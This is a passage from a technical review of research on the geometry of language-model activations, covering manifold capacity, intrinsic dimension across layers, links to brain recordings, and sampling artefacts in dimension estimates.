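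Mamou and colleagues labelled words in five ways: by the word itself (80 frequent words), part of speech (33 tags), semantic tag (61 tags that classify words by what they contribute to the meaning), type of named entity, such as people and places, and dependency depth (22 levels). Dependency depth is the number of grammatical links between a word and the root of its sentence, usually the main verb. For nearly every label, they sampled 50 occurrences and averaged the results over five such samples. Clouds of 50 points with no structure have a capacity of 2/50, or 0.04. Shuffling the labels reduced the measured capacity to about this value, so any capacity above it reflects the labels.

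| Labels | Capacity across layers, word replaced by a blank | Capacity across layers, word visible |
|---|---|---|
| Words | Rises | Falls steeply |
| Parts of speech | Rises | Falls less steeply |
| Semantic tags | Rises | Falls slightly |
| Named entities | Rises | Stays about the same |
| Dependency depth | Falls | Stays about the same |

To fill a blank, BERT has to use the other words. In "Shares ___ sharply on Monday", narrowing the options to "rose" and "fell" also identifies the missing word as a past-tense verb. This may be why the part-of-speech clouds separated even though nobody had trained BERT to recognise parts of speech. Relative to the first layer, their capacity grew about as much as that of the words.

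The clouds became more separable because their radius and dimension fell and their centres became less correlated. In a BERT with random weights, the capacity of the masked words declined with depth, so the rise in the trained model must come from training.

When the words are visible, their clouds are most separable before the first layer. After that, the clouds widen and gain dimensions, and their centres become more correlated, all of which makes them harder to separate. The capacity for words fell by about 0.6, compared with 0.06 for semantic tags. Context blurs the identity of a word but adds information about its role in the sentence, and for named entities the two effects roughly cancelled out.

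Part-of-speech clouds are hard to interpret because many words always have the same tag. "The" is a determiner in any context, so a model that separates words will also separate some parts of speech. To isolate the effect of context, Mamou and colleagues picked 25 words that can each take at least three tags, such as "back", "close" and "cut". For these words, part-of-speech capacity rose with depth even though the words were visible. The effect was strongest in the middle layers, perhaps because the last layers help identify the word itself, which depends less on its part of speech.

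A tag's separability across layers also depended on how many different words share the tag. Determiners and prepositions are small, closed classes, and their clouds behaved like those of single words, starting out well separated and then spreading. Nouns and verbs include thousands of words, and their clouds were tangled from the start and changed little.

Dependency depth differs from the other labels because it is a quantity. Manifold capacity depends on whether flat boundaries can separate arbitrary groupings of the categories, such as depths 1, 4 and 7 from all the others. If the clouds lie in order along a line, a flat boundary can separate shallow words from deep ones but not odd depths from even ones. A model could therefore represent depth in order and still have a low manifold capacity for it. Mamou and colleagues suggest that a regression task, which would test how well the activations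 predict depth as a number, might suit such labels better. The same limitation applies to temperature, age and other graded concepts.

### Emotion, topic and intent in the same sentences

In a model that generates text, the last token of a prompt plays a role similar to BERT's masked token, while the tokens of the sentence itself are more like BERT's visible words. Kirsanov and colleagues compared these two kinds of token in the base version of Llama 3.1 8B, which has not been trained to follow instructions.

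In the sentence averages, solved examples increased capacity, with the largest gain around layer 12, while an instruction hardly helped. The examples reduced the participation ratio of each emotion cloud and changed how the clouds were oriented relative to one another. Surprisingly, the clouds looked much the same whether Kirsanov and colleagues labelled the examples with the correct emotion names, arbitrary letters, or names swapped consistently so that joyful sentences were labelled "Anger". At this stage, the benefit seems to come from exposure to similar sentences.

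The labels mattered more at the last token, where letter codes gave a much lower capacity than emotion names. A model that has to output "Joy" can use what it learned about that word in training, whereas an arbitrary letter gets its meaning only from the prompt. But swapped names gave about the same capacity as correct ones, even though the model followed neither the swapped labels nor the original ones reliably.

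### Separable clouds and wrong answers

A model's activations can separate emotions well even when the model names the wrong one. The model scores the token "Joy" with a vector of weights, called its unembedding vector, which is fixed after training. The boundary between "Joy" and "Fear" therefore depends on the difference between their unembedding vectors. If the activations for the two emotions separate along some other direction, a newly trained classifier could tell them apart, but the model's own output layer would make mistakes.

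Kirsanov and colleagues found strong evidence of this problem when they repeated the test with different sets of five solved examples. Accuracy ranged from below 10% to about 60%, depending on the set, but capacity at the final layer barely changed. The five best and five worst runs had nearly identical capacities at every layer. Even the worst runs had a higher capacity than the prompt with an instruction, although that prompt was more accurate than most prompts with so few examples.

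An accuracy below 10% is worse than guessing among five emotions, which would give 20%. The scoring rule may explain part of this. An answer counted as correct only if the first token of the right label had the highest score in the vocabulary, so a model that produced some other word got no credit. Some of the failures may therefore be failures to answer in the expected form. These would still be readout failures, but less interesting ones than confusing joy with fear. Kirsanov and colleagues did not directly compare the model's output layer with a classifier trained on the same activations, which would measure the size of the mismatch, but leave this to future work.

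In other experiments, capacity predicts accuracy well. When Mamou and colleagues fine-tuned BERT to label parts of speech, its capacity for those categories rose from 0.09 to 0.24 in 50 training steps, and its F1 score, which combines precision and recall, rose from 0.04 to 0.87. Capacity and F1 had a correlation of 0.93, though over only five checkpoints.

Xiong, Ji-An and colleagues (2026), in *Large language models reorganize representational geometry during in-context learning*, found a similar relationship in eight models with 1 to 27 billion parameters. They divided sentences about everyday moral situations into two classes by whether the model's activation for each sentence was positive or negative along a chosen principal component. The model then saw labelled sentences and had to label a new one. It learned the division well when the component was among the first eight, which have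 the most variance, and poorly for components 32, 128 and 512. Across all conditions, accuracy correlated at 0.83 with capacity at the final layer, −0.78 with radius and −0.87 with dimension.

These findings are compatible with the nearly constant capacity in the emotion experiment. Xiong and colleagues compared easy tasks with nearly impossible ones, and prompts containing a few examples with prompts containing several hundred. Kirsanov and colleagues varied only which examples the prompt contained, keeping the task and the number of examples fixed. Capacity can predict which tasks a model will learn from examples without predicting which five examples will work. Even in the experiments of Xiong and colleagues, the readout seems not to have used all the available information, since simple linear learners using the same final activations could be more accurate than the model.

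### Preparing for one task at the expense of another

Every sentence in the emotion dataset is also labelled with a topic and an intent, so Kirsanov and colleagues could prompt the model for one task and measure the clouds formed by another task's labels. Three kinds of prompt and three sets of labels gave nine combinations.

In the sentence averages, adding solved examples of any task raised the capacity for all the label sets, especially the matching one. Examples of topic classification, for instance, also made the emotions easier to separate. At the last token, this held only in the earlier layers. In the later layers, adding more topic examples made the emotions less separable, while the topics stayed highly separable from about layer 12 to the end. As the model computes its answer, features that the answer doesn't depend on seem to become less separable.

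The participation ratio of the emotion clouds fell as the number of examples grew, whether the examples were about emotion or something else, so the sizes of the clouds do not explain the loss of separability. The two cases differed in how each cloud's directions of spread lined up with the vector from the origin to its centre. Clouds can therefore become flatter and harder to separate at the same time, which makes a falling dimension a poor substitute for measuring separability.

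Soft prompts produced an even sharper trade-off. A soft prompt is a short sequence of vectors trained to make the model give the right answers while the model's weights stay fixed. The model was more accurate with soft prompts than with solved examples, but the peak around layer 12 did not appear, and the matching clouds were less separable at the last token. Soft prompts also greatly reduced the capacity for unrelated labels. Higher accuracy with lower capacity makes sense if soft prompts help mainly by aligning the clouds with the output layer.

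Kirsanov and colleagues repeated their experiments on Gemma 2 2B, a smaller Google model. They also ran the single-task tests on two standard datasets, one of news topics and one of question types, with about 65 texts per category. All the tasks required the model to choose one label from a short list. Another language model wrote the sentences in the main dataset, and natural text is likely to be messier.

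A prompt's task can also serve as its category. In *From Compression to Expansion*, Jiang, Dong and colleagues (2025) wrote 100 prompts per task, each with 15 solved examples of a simple operation, such as capitalising a letter or giving the next one in the alphabet. For each pair of tasks, they divided the average variance of the two clouds by the squared distance between their centres. A low ratio means the clouds are tight relative to the distance between them.

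The ratio fell through the early layers and rose again in the later ones. This U-shape appeared in Llama 3, several other transformers, and Mamba, a model that doesn't use attention. In a 6.7-billion-parameter model with published training checkpoints, the curve was flat before training and became U-shaped during it. When Jiang and colleagues copied an activation into a prompt without examples, the model performed the task best if the activation came from the layer where the ratio was lowest. After that layer, the output layer could increasingly decode the answer from the activation. Jiang and colleagues conclude that the early layers identify which task the examples demonstrate and the later layers apply it to the question. However, the rise in the ratio does not prove that the tasks became harder to separate, because spread along the boundary between two clouds raises the variance without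 bringing either cloud closer to the boundary.

### Separability from one reasoning step to the next

Separability can also change from token to token as a model writes. Chun and colleagues tracked this while Ministral 3 8B Reasoning, an open model from Mistral, evaluated logical expressions such as ((True and False) or (True xor True)). An "xor" expression is true when exactly one of its two values is true. The main dataset had 256 expressions, each with 31 operations arranged in a tree, with the results of lower operations feeding into higher ones. When the model wrote out its steps, 99.2% of its final answers were correct, compared with 59% when it had to answer immediately.

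The prompt required the model to write, for each operation, a header with the operation's number, a line with the logic and a line with the result. This fixed format let the researchers line up all 256 responses and compare activations at the same point, such as the colon just before a result. They labelled each activation by whether the correct result of a given operation was true or false, and calculated the capacity for the two clouds of activations.

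Suppose operation 1 is "True or False", operation 2 is "False xor True", and operation 3 joins their results with "and". At layer 20, the capacity for operation 1 rises while the model processes it, peaks just before the model outputs the result, and soon falls back to near chance. When the model reaches operation 3, the capacity for operations 1 and 2 rises again, to a lower peak. The first rise begins in layers 13 to 15 and has spread to all layers by the time the result is due. The separation then fades quickly in the middle layers and more slowly in the early layers.

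Copying doesn't explain the second peak. In the standard format, the model copies the results of operations 1 and 2 into the logic line for operation 3, so the peak could have come from preparing to write them. Chun and colleagues tested this by telling the model to leave those values out and, in a stricter version, to replace the whole logic line with asterisks. The peak remained. They conclude that the separation is functionally necessary for the next step, but showing that would require removing the separation and checking whether the model then fails.

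The same pattern appeared in a task closer to ordinary language. The model read a paragraph about an applicant, found the person's age, income, credit score and savings among irrelevant details, compared each with a given threshold, and combined the four results to determine whether the applicant was eligible. Capacity for each criterion peaked when the model evaluated it and again when the model combined the result with another.

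Chun and colleagues repeated parts of the study with other models and with a looser format, in which the model explained each decision in its own words. The peaks appeared every time, but some of the models performed much worse:

| Model | Task | Final answers correct | All steps correct |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ministral 3 8B Reasoning | Logic | 99.2% | 98.0% |
| Qwen2.5-14B-Instruct | Logic | 96.9% | 94.5% |
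| gpt-oss-20b | Logic | 78.1% | 66.4% |
| Ministral 3 8B Reasoning | Eligibility, fixed format | 100% | 100% |
| Ministral 3 8B Reasoning | Eligibility, own words | 83.2% | 77.0% |
| Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct | Eligibility, own words | 64.8% | 43.4% |

The model gpt-oss-20b also broke the required format in a quarter of its responses. The labels record the correct result of each operation, not the result the model reached, so every mistake puts a point in the wrong cloud and may weaken the peak. The results for gpt-oss-20b and Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct are therefore weak replications, and Qwen2.5-14B-Instruct provides the best support from a second model. All the models are small or medium-sized, and both tasks have a fixed structure that the researchers knew in advance. It is unknown whether the pattern holds in an open-ended mathematical proof, where nobody can list the steps beforehand.

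Throughout the reasoning, both the TwoNN estimate and the participation ratio of the activations stayed near 10. Chun and colleagues interpret this as the model keeping separable only the few results it currently needs, instead of using a new direction for every result. A dimension near 10 is consistent with this interpretation but does not establish it, because a few high-variance directions would keep the participation ratio low however many results the activation contained. The study also has no comparison with a model that keeps all its results separable.

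### Retrievable and separable information

The capacity for an operation fell soon after the model had solved it, and the two clouds were no longer easy to separate in most low-dimensional views of the activations. Linear probes trained to find the result could still identify it with over 90% accuracy while the model worked on the next two operations. Chun and colleagues use "readiness" for how easily the clouds separate in such views and "retention" for whether a trained probe can still recover the result.

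The two can differ because a probe can rely on a single direction that random projections mostly miss. In 4,096 dimensions, a random 50-dimensional subspace typically lies at an angle of about 84 degrees to any given direction. If the clouds differ only along that direction, projecting them onto the subspace keeps about a ninth of the difference.

The direction that best separated an operation's true cases from its false ones also changed between when the model solved the operation and when it later reused the result. The two directions were nearly at right angles. During reuse, the direction depended mainly on whether the result was the left or right input of the new operation, wherever the operation was in the tree. This suggests that the model applies one general procedure to all the operations. Chun and colleagues propose that it rotates a finished result out of the directions in use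 to prevent interference.

Attention can retrieve results from earlier tokens, so the model doesn't have to carry every result forward in the current token's activation. Consistent with this, the more the model attended to the position where it had solved an input, the more separable that input became at the current token (correlation 0.72). The correlation doesn't show which causes the other, but retrieval by attention would explain how separability can fall and then rise again.

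Probes and capacity had already given similarly conflicting results for BERT. Earlier work with probes had found that parts of speech became easier to identify in deeper layers, whereas Mamou and colleagues found that the capacity of these categories fell with depth when the words were visible. A classifier trained on 80% of the data became more accurate with depth, as in the earlier work, but one trained on 10% became less accurate. The adjective and verb uses of a single word, such as "close", moved apart, while across the whole vocabulary the parts of speech became more tangled. A classifier with enough examples can probably learn many small, word-specific differences that one with few examples misses.

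High capacity does not guarantee that a model can use the information. In the failed emotion runs, the clouds were highly separable at the final layer, but the output layer gave the wrong answers. The term "readiness" therefore slightly overstates what capacity measures. Capacity describes how well flat boundaries would separate the categories in typical projections of the activations, whereas a model has one particular set of weights and can also compute nonlinear functions. To show that the model uses a category, researchers need to change the activations and observe the output.

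### Learning a category from a few examples

Capacity is one of several ways to relate the shape of clouds to classification. In 2022, Sorscher and colleagues developed another theory, for vision, of how well a simple classifier can learn a new category from a few examples. The classifier averages each category's examples to form a prototype and assigns each new item to the nearest prototype. The theory predicts the classifier's error from the clouds' radius and dimension, the distance between their centres, and how closely the directions of spread align with the line between the centres. Kishida reviews the derivation in *A geometric theory of few-shot learning*.

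In this theory, a higher dimension can be an advantage. A cloud of radius 1 that spreads evenly over 25 dimensions extends about 0.2 along each of them, but only 0.1 if it spreads over 100. Spreading the same variation over more dimensions leaves less of it along the line between the two prototypes, where it could cause mistakes. In capacity theory, by contrast, more dimensions at the same radius make separation harder, because a boundary has to keep every point of each cloud on the correct side.

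In *Neural Representational Geometry of Concepts in Large Language Models*, Schrage, Irie and Sompolinsky (2024) applied this theory to activations from various layers of LLaMA-3-8B and confirmed that it also applies to one of OpenAI's text-embedding models. They report that some of the geometric properties, and how they vary across layers, are unique to language models.

In the experiments of Xiong and colleagues, a prototype classifier also described the answers better than five other learning rules. Yet the more accurate conditions had a lower dimension. The radius was smaller in those conditions too, so the correlations cannot isolate the effect of dimension. Whether a low dimension helps depends on what else changes and on what the classifier has to do.

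### The choice of labels

All these measurements depend on categories that the researchers chose in advance. The 500 sentences in the emotion experiment can be divided into two groups in more than 10¹⁵⁰ ways, and Kirsanov and colleagues tested three sets of labels. Finding that emotions are separable does not establish that emotion is one of the main ways the model organises the sentences. In the puzzle experiment by Mondorf and colleagues, for example, the concepts the researchers had designed the puzzles around matched the activations less well than the operations needed to solve them.

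A category may also be separable because it correlates with another property. If most of the fearful sentences in a dataset were about illness, a model that represented only topics would appear to represent fear. Kirsanov and colleagues reduced this risk by generating sentences for many combinations of emotion, topic and intent. But researchers can balance a dataset only for the properties they think of, and natural text is rarely balanced.

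Xiong and colleagues derived their labels from the activations rather than from human categories. The models learned these divisions from examples as long as the divisions followed directions of high variance, even though they need not match any familiar category. A study that measures only emotions, topics or parts of speech would miss them. Finding groups that nobody has named requires methods that ignore labels until the end, such as density-peak clustering, which researchers have used to check whether exam questions group by subject.

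## The dimension of representations from first layer to last

Intrinsic dimension can describe the activations for a labelled category or the whole data manifold, the cloud of activations from a varied sample of text. In most language models, the estimated dimension of the data manifold is low near the input, rises to a peak in the early or middle layers and then falls, often with a smaller second peak near the output.

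### The usual profile

In *The geometry of hidden representations of large transformer models*, Valeriani, Doimo and colleagues (2023) measured the dimension across the layers of transformers trained on images and proteins, and ran a preliminary test of one language model on one dataset. They averaged the activations of all the tokens in each input and used TwoNN to estimate the dimension. It peaked in the early layers, fell, and, less consistently, rose again towards the last layers.

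*Emergence of a High-Dimensional Abstraction Phase in Language Transformers* (Cheng, Doimo and colleagues, 2024) extended this to five language models: Llama 3 8B, Mistral 7B, Pythia 6.9B, OLMo 7B and OPT 6.7B. All five have 32 layers and activations of 4,096 numbers, so their layers are easy to compare. The text came from three corpora, which were books, Wikipedia, and the Pile, a mixture of web pages, code, research papers and other sources. The researchers drew 50,000 sequences of 20 words from each corpus, divided them into five groups of 10,000, and kept the activation of each sequence's last token. They estimated the dimension with Gride.

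The estimates were in the tens at most layers, far below 4,096. In four of the models, the peak began around layer 6 or 7 and was mostly over by layer 20. In OPT, it came later, from about layer 17 to layer 23. All the models had a second peak near the output, but it was as high as the main one only in OLMo. The researchers retested two of the models with sequences of 128 words and got very similar results. *Latent Semantic Manifolds in Large Language Models* (2026) reports the same profile in six smaller models, with peaks of about 19 to 22 dimensions, although their activations contain 768 to 2,048 numbers.

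A control with shuffled text helps rule out the simplest explanation, that the estimate just reflects how varied the input is. Cheng and colleagues shuffled all the words of each corpus before cutting it into sequences, which preserved word frequencies but destroyed grammar and meaning. Random sequences are, if anything, more varied than sentences, yet their dimension stayed low at every layer. Untrained models had no peak either, even with normal text. The peak therefore depends on both a trained model and text with some structure.

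### What changes at the peak

Cheng and colleagues argue that the layers where dimension peaks are the first to hold a full linguistic analysis of the input and the first whose activations transfer well to other tasks. They also argue that these are the layers where different models resemble one another.

To test the claim about linguistic analysis, they trained small classifiers on the activations of each layer. Two tasks concerned the surface of the text, namely how long a sentence is and which words it contains, and accuracy on both fell as the dimension rose. Three other tasks required grammar or meaning, such as detecting an ungrammatical sentence or a word that makes no sense in context. Accuracy on these generally reached its highest level within the peak and then stayed there. In OPT, the peak comes about ten layers later than in the other models. Accuracy on sentence length also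 fell later in OPT, and accuracy on the harder tasks reached its highest level later, so these changes are linked to the peak itself and not just to a certain depth.

The layers after the peak have a lower dimension but do about as well on tests of grammar and meaning. A high dimension may accompany building this information, but it can't be necessary for keeping it. Information about individual words became easier to recover again after the peak, probably because the model was preparing to output a word.

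The evidence on transfer is similar. Linear classifiers learned to recognise positive film reviews and toxic comments from the activations. Their accuracy levelled off within the peak in dimension and remained high in later layers.

To compare models, the researchers used a measure called information imbalance. It takes each sequence's nearest neighbour in one set of activations and finds that neighbour's rank in another set, where the closest has rank 1. The ranks are then averaged and scaled so that 0 means the neighbours match and 1 means that neighbours in the first set give no information about those in the second. With 10,000 sequences, an imbalance of 0.1 corresponds to an average rank of 500. Between two models, the imbalance was consistently low where their peaks coincided, but it sometimes differed by direction. Neighbours in Pythia and OPT, the models with the highest dimensions,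 predicted neighbours in the other models better than the reverse. Some pairs of layers outside the peaks also matched well, so models can have similar representations even where the dimension is not high.

Within a single model, sequences that were neighbours at the layer where dimension peaks were often far apart at the first layer. This fits the loss of surface information, since sequences that end in the same word start out close together whatever they mean.

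Cheng and colleagues also found that models with an earlier peak predicted text better. Across 15 combinations of model and corpus, the onset of the peak had a rank correlation of 0.65 with the model's average prediction error. They suggest that a model which finishes analysing its input sooner has more layers left to refine its prediction. This is weak evidence, because the 15 combinations come from only five models, one of which peaks much later than the rest. The height of the peak correlated less strongly with prediction error (−0.46, p = 0.09).

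These results conflict with those of Valeriani and colleagues, who found that semantic information built up in the valley after the peak, while the dimension was falling. Cheng and colleagues attribute the difference partly to method. Valeriani and colleagues averaged over tokens and classified each input by its nearest neighbours, whereas Cheng and colleagues used the last token and trained a classifier. The choice of classifier could matter a great deal, because a trained classifier can pick out a category from one direction with little variance, but a nearest-neighbour classifier works only if the category has a large effect on the distances between points. A category could therefore become decodable at the peak and start to dominate the distances only later, once other kinds of variation had shrunk. Applying both classifiers to the same activations would test this.

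### How the estimate can rise when the true dimension cannot

In the strict mathematical sense, the dimension can decrease from one layer to the next but never increase. *Rethinking Intrinsic Dimension Estimation in Neural Representations* proves this from the fact that a layer can stretch the distance between two points only by a limited factor. Such a map can't spread a line out into a sheet. For language models, the strict dimension is zero at every layer, because a finite vocabulary allows only countably many inputs, and a countable set of points has dimension zero.

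A layer can raise the dimension measured at the scale of the sample. If points are scattered about a centimetre apart over a ribbon one metre long and as wide as a hair, they nearly form a line, and any estimate based on neighbours will give a dimension of 1. If a layer stretches the ribbon until it is a metre wide, the same points spread over a sheet and the estimate rises to 2, even though the ribbon had two dimensions all along.

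The paper attributes the rise in three language models to near and far neighbours moving away by similar amounts in the early layers, which shrank the ratios of their distances towards 1. For example, if a point's two nearest neighbours move from distances of 1.0 and 1.2 to 3.0 and 3.2, the ratio falls from 1.2 to about 1.07. If every point had these ratios, the TwoNN estimate would rise from 5.5 to 15.5. Multiplying all distances by the same factor would not change the estimate.

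The estimates also closely followed the entropy of the eigenvalues, which measures how evenly the variance is spread over linear directions. The paper therefore interprets the usual profile as variance spreading over more directions in the early layers and concentrating in fewer later on. This is a weaker claim than saying that the model adds degrees of freedom to its input and then removes them. The shuffled-text result still holds, because representations of normal text spread out in the middle layers in a way that those of shuffled text don't.

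### Dimension and sentence structure

If the peak reflects linguistic analysis, sentences that need more analysis might have a higher dimension there. A single sentence is one point at each layer and has no dimension of its own, so the comparison has to be between clouds of many sentences with the same construction. Baroni, Cheng and colleagues (2026), in *Tracing the complexity profiles of different linguistic phenomena through the intrinsic dimension*, made such comparisons in six models with 7 to 14 billion parameters. They used TwoNN on the last token and built their datasets from pairs of sentences like these:

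| More complex | Simpler | Where the complex type has the higher dimension |
|---|---|---|
| The blacksmith is babbling that the politicians are doubting … | The blacksmith is babbling and the politicians are doubting … | From about the usual peak to the end |
| The potters that the politicians advised were waiting | The politicians advised the potters that were waiting | Mostly before the usual peak |
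| The friend of the mother who gave birth got cold | The boy of the mother who gave birth got cold | At most depths, by a small margin |

The first pair contrasts subordination, where each clause sits inside the one before it, with coordination, where the clauses are joined side by side. The full sentences have four clauses, and the two versions differ only in using "that" or "and", so vocabulary can't explain the gap in dimension. The gap may arise because clause order affects meaning more in subordination. Swapping a subordinate clause with its main clause changes who is talking about what, while swapping two coordinated clauses changes little. In five of the six models, the gap appeared at or just before the layers where the dimension of ordinary text peaks. In Qwen 2.5 14B, it appeared considerably earlier.

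In the second pair, the complex version separates "potters" from its verb. This structure, called centre-embedding, is harder for people to read. The complex version's dimension was higher in the early layers, but the two curves met around the usual peak and then crossed in four models. Baroni and colleagues think this is because the simpler sentence ends inside its nested clause, where they took the activation. The explanation is reasonable, but they arrived at it after seeing the result.

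The third pair tests ambiguity. A boy can't give birth, so "who gave birth" must describe the mother, but with "friend" it could describe either person. The difference in dimension was small and had no clear connection to the usual peak.

Baroni and colleagues also removed one layer at a time and checked whether the model still predicted the same next word. In four of the models, removing a layer at the usual peak changed the prediction more often than removing a neighbouring layer, especially for subordinated sentences. In Gemma 2 9B the effect was stronger for coordinated sentences, and in Qwen it came just after the peak. For the other two contrasts, the more complex version was no more sensitive to layer removal than the simpler one. This experiment suggests that the peak layers matter for processing nested clauses, but it doesn't isolate the effect of dimension, because removing a layer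 removes everything the layer does.

The subordination result is stronger because the words were closely matched. *Local and Global Regimes of Geometric Complexity in Language Model Representations* (Osman, Baroni and Macocco, 2026) shows that comparisons without such matching can mislead. In Qwen3 8B, nouns seemed to have a much higher dimension than prepositions at nearly every layer, but the sample contained more than 2,600 different nouns and only about 43 prepositions. When the researchers used 25 words of each kind, with similar frequencies and 400 occurrences per word, prepositions had the higher dimension.

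### Layers that predict brain activity

Researchers can test the middle layers with brain recordings, which don't depend on a linguist's choice of tasks. People listen to stories while a scanner or electrodes record their brain activity, and a language model processes the same words. Researchers then fit a linear model to predict the recordings from one layer's activations, and test it on stories they held back. Activations from the middle layers usually give the best predictions.

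*Evidence from fMRI Supports a Two-Phase Abstraction Process in Language Models* compared each layer's dimension with how well that layer predicted brain activity, using scans of three people who had each heard about 20 hours of podcasts. In each of four language models, layers with a higher intrinsic dimension predicted brain activity better, with correlations between 0.85 and 0.96. The participation ratio, another measure of dimension, gave similar results in the three OPT models but a correlation of −0.05 in Pythia 6.9B, possibly because of outlier dimensions.

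*Abstraction Induces the Brain Alignment of Language and Speech Models* extended the comparison to six language models, three speech models, and electrode recordings from nine people who had heard a 30-minute podcast. Across the language models, the rank correlation between a layer's dimension and how well it predicted brain activity was 0.88 for the scans and 0.83 for the electrodes. The layer with the highest dimension was usually within one layer of the layer that best predicted brain activity, and never more than five layers away. However, for the scans, the correlation was not significant in Pythia 160M or in the small speech model WavLM Base+.

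The main value of this work is its evidence against some researchers' rival explanation, that language models resemble the brain because both learn by predicting the next word. If so, the layers that best predict the next word should also best predict brain activity. But next-word prediction kept improving until the last layer of every language model, whereas brain prediction was best between 40% and 70% of the way through. In a statistical model that included both dimension and next-word prediction, dimension accounted for the fit to the brain scans and next-word prediction added nothing. For the electrode recordings, both mattered, but the effect of dimension was about four times as large.

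This is still a correlation between two curves that rise and fall over the same layers, and any third property with a similar curve would correlate with both. Training provides slight further evidence of a link. As Pythia 6.9B learned, the peaks in dimension and in brain prediction moved and ended up at about the same layers, so neither peak is simply a result of a layer's position. But many other properties also change during training, and some of them could have moved both peaks.

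The researchers then trained WavLM Base+ so that its ninth layer predicted the brain scans better. This also raised the layer's dimension and made it easier to decode the meaning of the speech. Training on brain data therefore raised the dimension, but raising the dimension wouldn't necessarily improve the fit to the brain. The training could have increased both by adding useful information about meaning. The experiment also used only one speech model, chosen because its fit to the brain had depended most on low-level features of sound. There is no comparable experiment here on a text model.

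A test with random features suggests that high dimension alone does very little to improve predictions of brain scans. The researchers gave each word a random vector and transformed these vectors into feature spaces of increasing dimension. Predictions improved slightly but levelled off at a correlation of about 0.04 with the recordings, even when the intrinsic dimension exceeded 150. The best layers of the trained models passed 0.1 with a lower dimension. The researchers conclude that high dimension results from learning rich features of language and is not itself the reason a layer predicts brain activity well.

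The layer with the highest dimension isn't always the best one, either. In *What Makes Linguistic Representations Good Models of High-Level Visual Perception*, Bavaresco, Klarić and colleagues (2026) used scans of eight people looking at 906 photographs. They passed written descriptions of the photographs through language models and used the models' representations to predict activity in visual areas that respond to faces, bodies and places. The two models that did best were both fine-tuned to represent whole texts. Their predictions were most accurate just after the last phase of high dimension, at layers 26 to 29 in one and 31 to 35 in the other. The same layers best matched people's judgements of how similar the photographs were. The most useful layers for this purpose may be those where the model has finished extracting the meaning and has begun to discard other variation, but the experiment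 doesn't test that.

### A fall in dimension during reasoning

*Unveiling the Reasoning Process of Large Language Models* found instead that the dimension dips in the middle layers of Qwen3 8B, with the same general pattern in four other models. The study ran the models on 50 questions from GSM8K, a set of school maths problems, and recorded the activation behind each of the first 30 or so words of every answer, which gave up to 1,500 points per layer. The researchers estimated the dimension with the maximum-likelihood method, using 20 neighbours.

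To test for abstract rules, the researchers wrote short sequences that follow a pattern such as ABBA, using different words for the same pattern, as in "cat dog dog cat" and "oil pig pig oil". Centred kernel alignment (CKA), which measures how similarly two sets of activations arrange matching items, was higher between the two sets of words in the middle layers. In those layers, a classifier that had learned the patterns from one set of words also worked better on the other set, while the visible word became harder to identify.

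Cheng and colleagues also found that the middle layers lose information about particular words and gain more abstract information that doesn't depend on them. The two studies differ only on whether the dimension rises or falls as this happens.

Llama 3.1 8B showed both patterns, so the model is not the cause. The dimension of its activations rose in the early layers when *Rethinking Intrinsic Dimension Estimation in Neural Representations* tested it on 10,000 Wikipedia passages, but dipped in the middle layers on the maths problems. The choice of text is a more likely explanation. The Wikipedia passages are varied, so their activations form a data manifold. The maths answers all belong to one task, so their activations are closer to a category manifold, with "solving a school maths problem" as the category.

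Cheng and colleagues also sampled differently, taking one point from each of 10,000 separate sequences, whereas the maths study took up to 30 consecutive points from each answer. A neighbourhood of 20 points could therefore fit inside a single answer, and the estimated dimension would then partly reflect how activations change from one word to the next. The study measured dimension on the maths problems but drew its evidence for shared rules from the artificial sequences, so it doesn't show that the activations for any one rule become lower-dimensional as the rule becomes shared.

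### How the whole can expand while its parts shrink

A data manifold can gain dimensions while every category manifold within it loses some, provided that the categories' centres spread out in new directions. Suppose a sample of text covers 1,000 topics. At an earlier layer, all the topics have the same centre, and each topic's cloud has a variance of 1 in the same four directions. The participation ratio is then 4 for both each topic and the whole sample. At a later layer, each topic still has a variance of 1 in the same two of those directions but no longer varies in the other two, so its participation ratio has fallen to 2. The topics' centres now have a variance of 1 in each of four new directions. The whole sample therefore varies equally in 2 + 4 = 6 directions, and its participation ratio has risen to 6.

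The intrinsic dimension of the whole sample could go either way, depending on how many texts there are per topic:

| Measure | Earlier layer | Later layer |
|---|---|---|
| Participation ratio of one topic | 4 | 2 |
| Participation ratio of the whole sample | 4 | 6 |
| Intrinsic dimension of the whole sample, 100 texts per topic | about 4 | about 2 |
| Intrinsic dimension of the whole sample, one text per topic | about 4 | about 6 |

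With 100 texts per topic, almost all of a point's nearest neighbours share its topic, so the estimated dimension describes variation within a topic. With one text per topic, every neighbour comes from a different topic, so the estimate also reflects how the topic centres are spread out. Random passages from a large corpus are closer to the second case, and 30 consecutive words from each of 50 maths answers are closer to the first. The estimate for the same model could therefore rise across layers in one study and fall in the other.

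Osman and colleagues demonstrated this dependence on sampling in real models, with words in place of topics. They used 10,000 passages ending in a noun each time and varied the number of different nouns from 1 to 10,000. With 100 nouns, each noun has 100 points. If Gride compares the 32nd and 64th neighbours, both can belong to the same noun, and the estimate reflects how one word varies with its context, whereas the 128th and 256th neighbours must belong to other nouns, so the estimate reflects how different words are arranged. In all eight models they tested, the estimate switched between the two where this counting argument predicted.

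The same switch can create a false peak in dimension. Through the early and middle layers, nearly all of a point's closest neighbours ended in the same word as the point itself. By the last layers of Qwen3 8B, this share had fallen to 20–40% in the samples with the most different nouns. In samples near the threshold, the neighbourhoods therefore began to include other words, and the dimension rose sharply near the output. Osman and colleagues consider this late peak an artefact. Cheng and colleagues' second peak could have a similar cause, since ordinary text mixes words that end hundreds of sequences with words that end only one, but nobody seems to have checked.

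However, the results of Osman and colleagues are also evidence against applying the topic example to every category. Their dimension estimates peaked in the middle layers for both single words and the whole set of nouns, so a noun's own cloud gained dimensions there along with the data manifold. The clouds of visible words in BERT also gained dimensions with depth.

Category manifolds have shrunk under other conditions. Mamou and colleagues found that the clouds of blanked-out words in BERT lost dimensions with depth, but they measured dimension by capacity theory, in an older kind of model, and did not also track the data manifold. The maths study tracked a single task and had no varied sample for comparison. Each half of the topic example therefore has some support, but from different models, measures and texts. To test both halves together, researchers would need to take one model and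 one balanced set of categories, and estimate the dimension of each category and of a mixed sample of the same size at every layer.

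## Clusters found without labels

A dimension estimate describes how many ways the points in a cloud vary, but a cloud with 15 dimensions could be one continuous mass or 50 separate clumps. To look for clumps, researchers run a clustering method on the activations alone, then compare the resulting groups with human categories. Even a good match needs checking, because points can group together for reasons that have little to do with meaning.

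### Exam questions that group by subject

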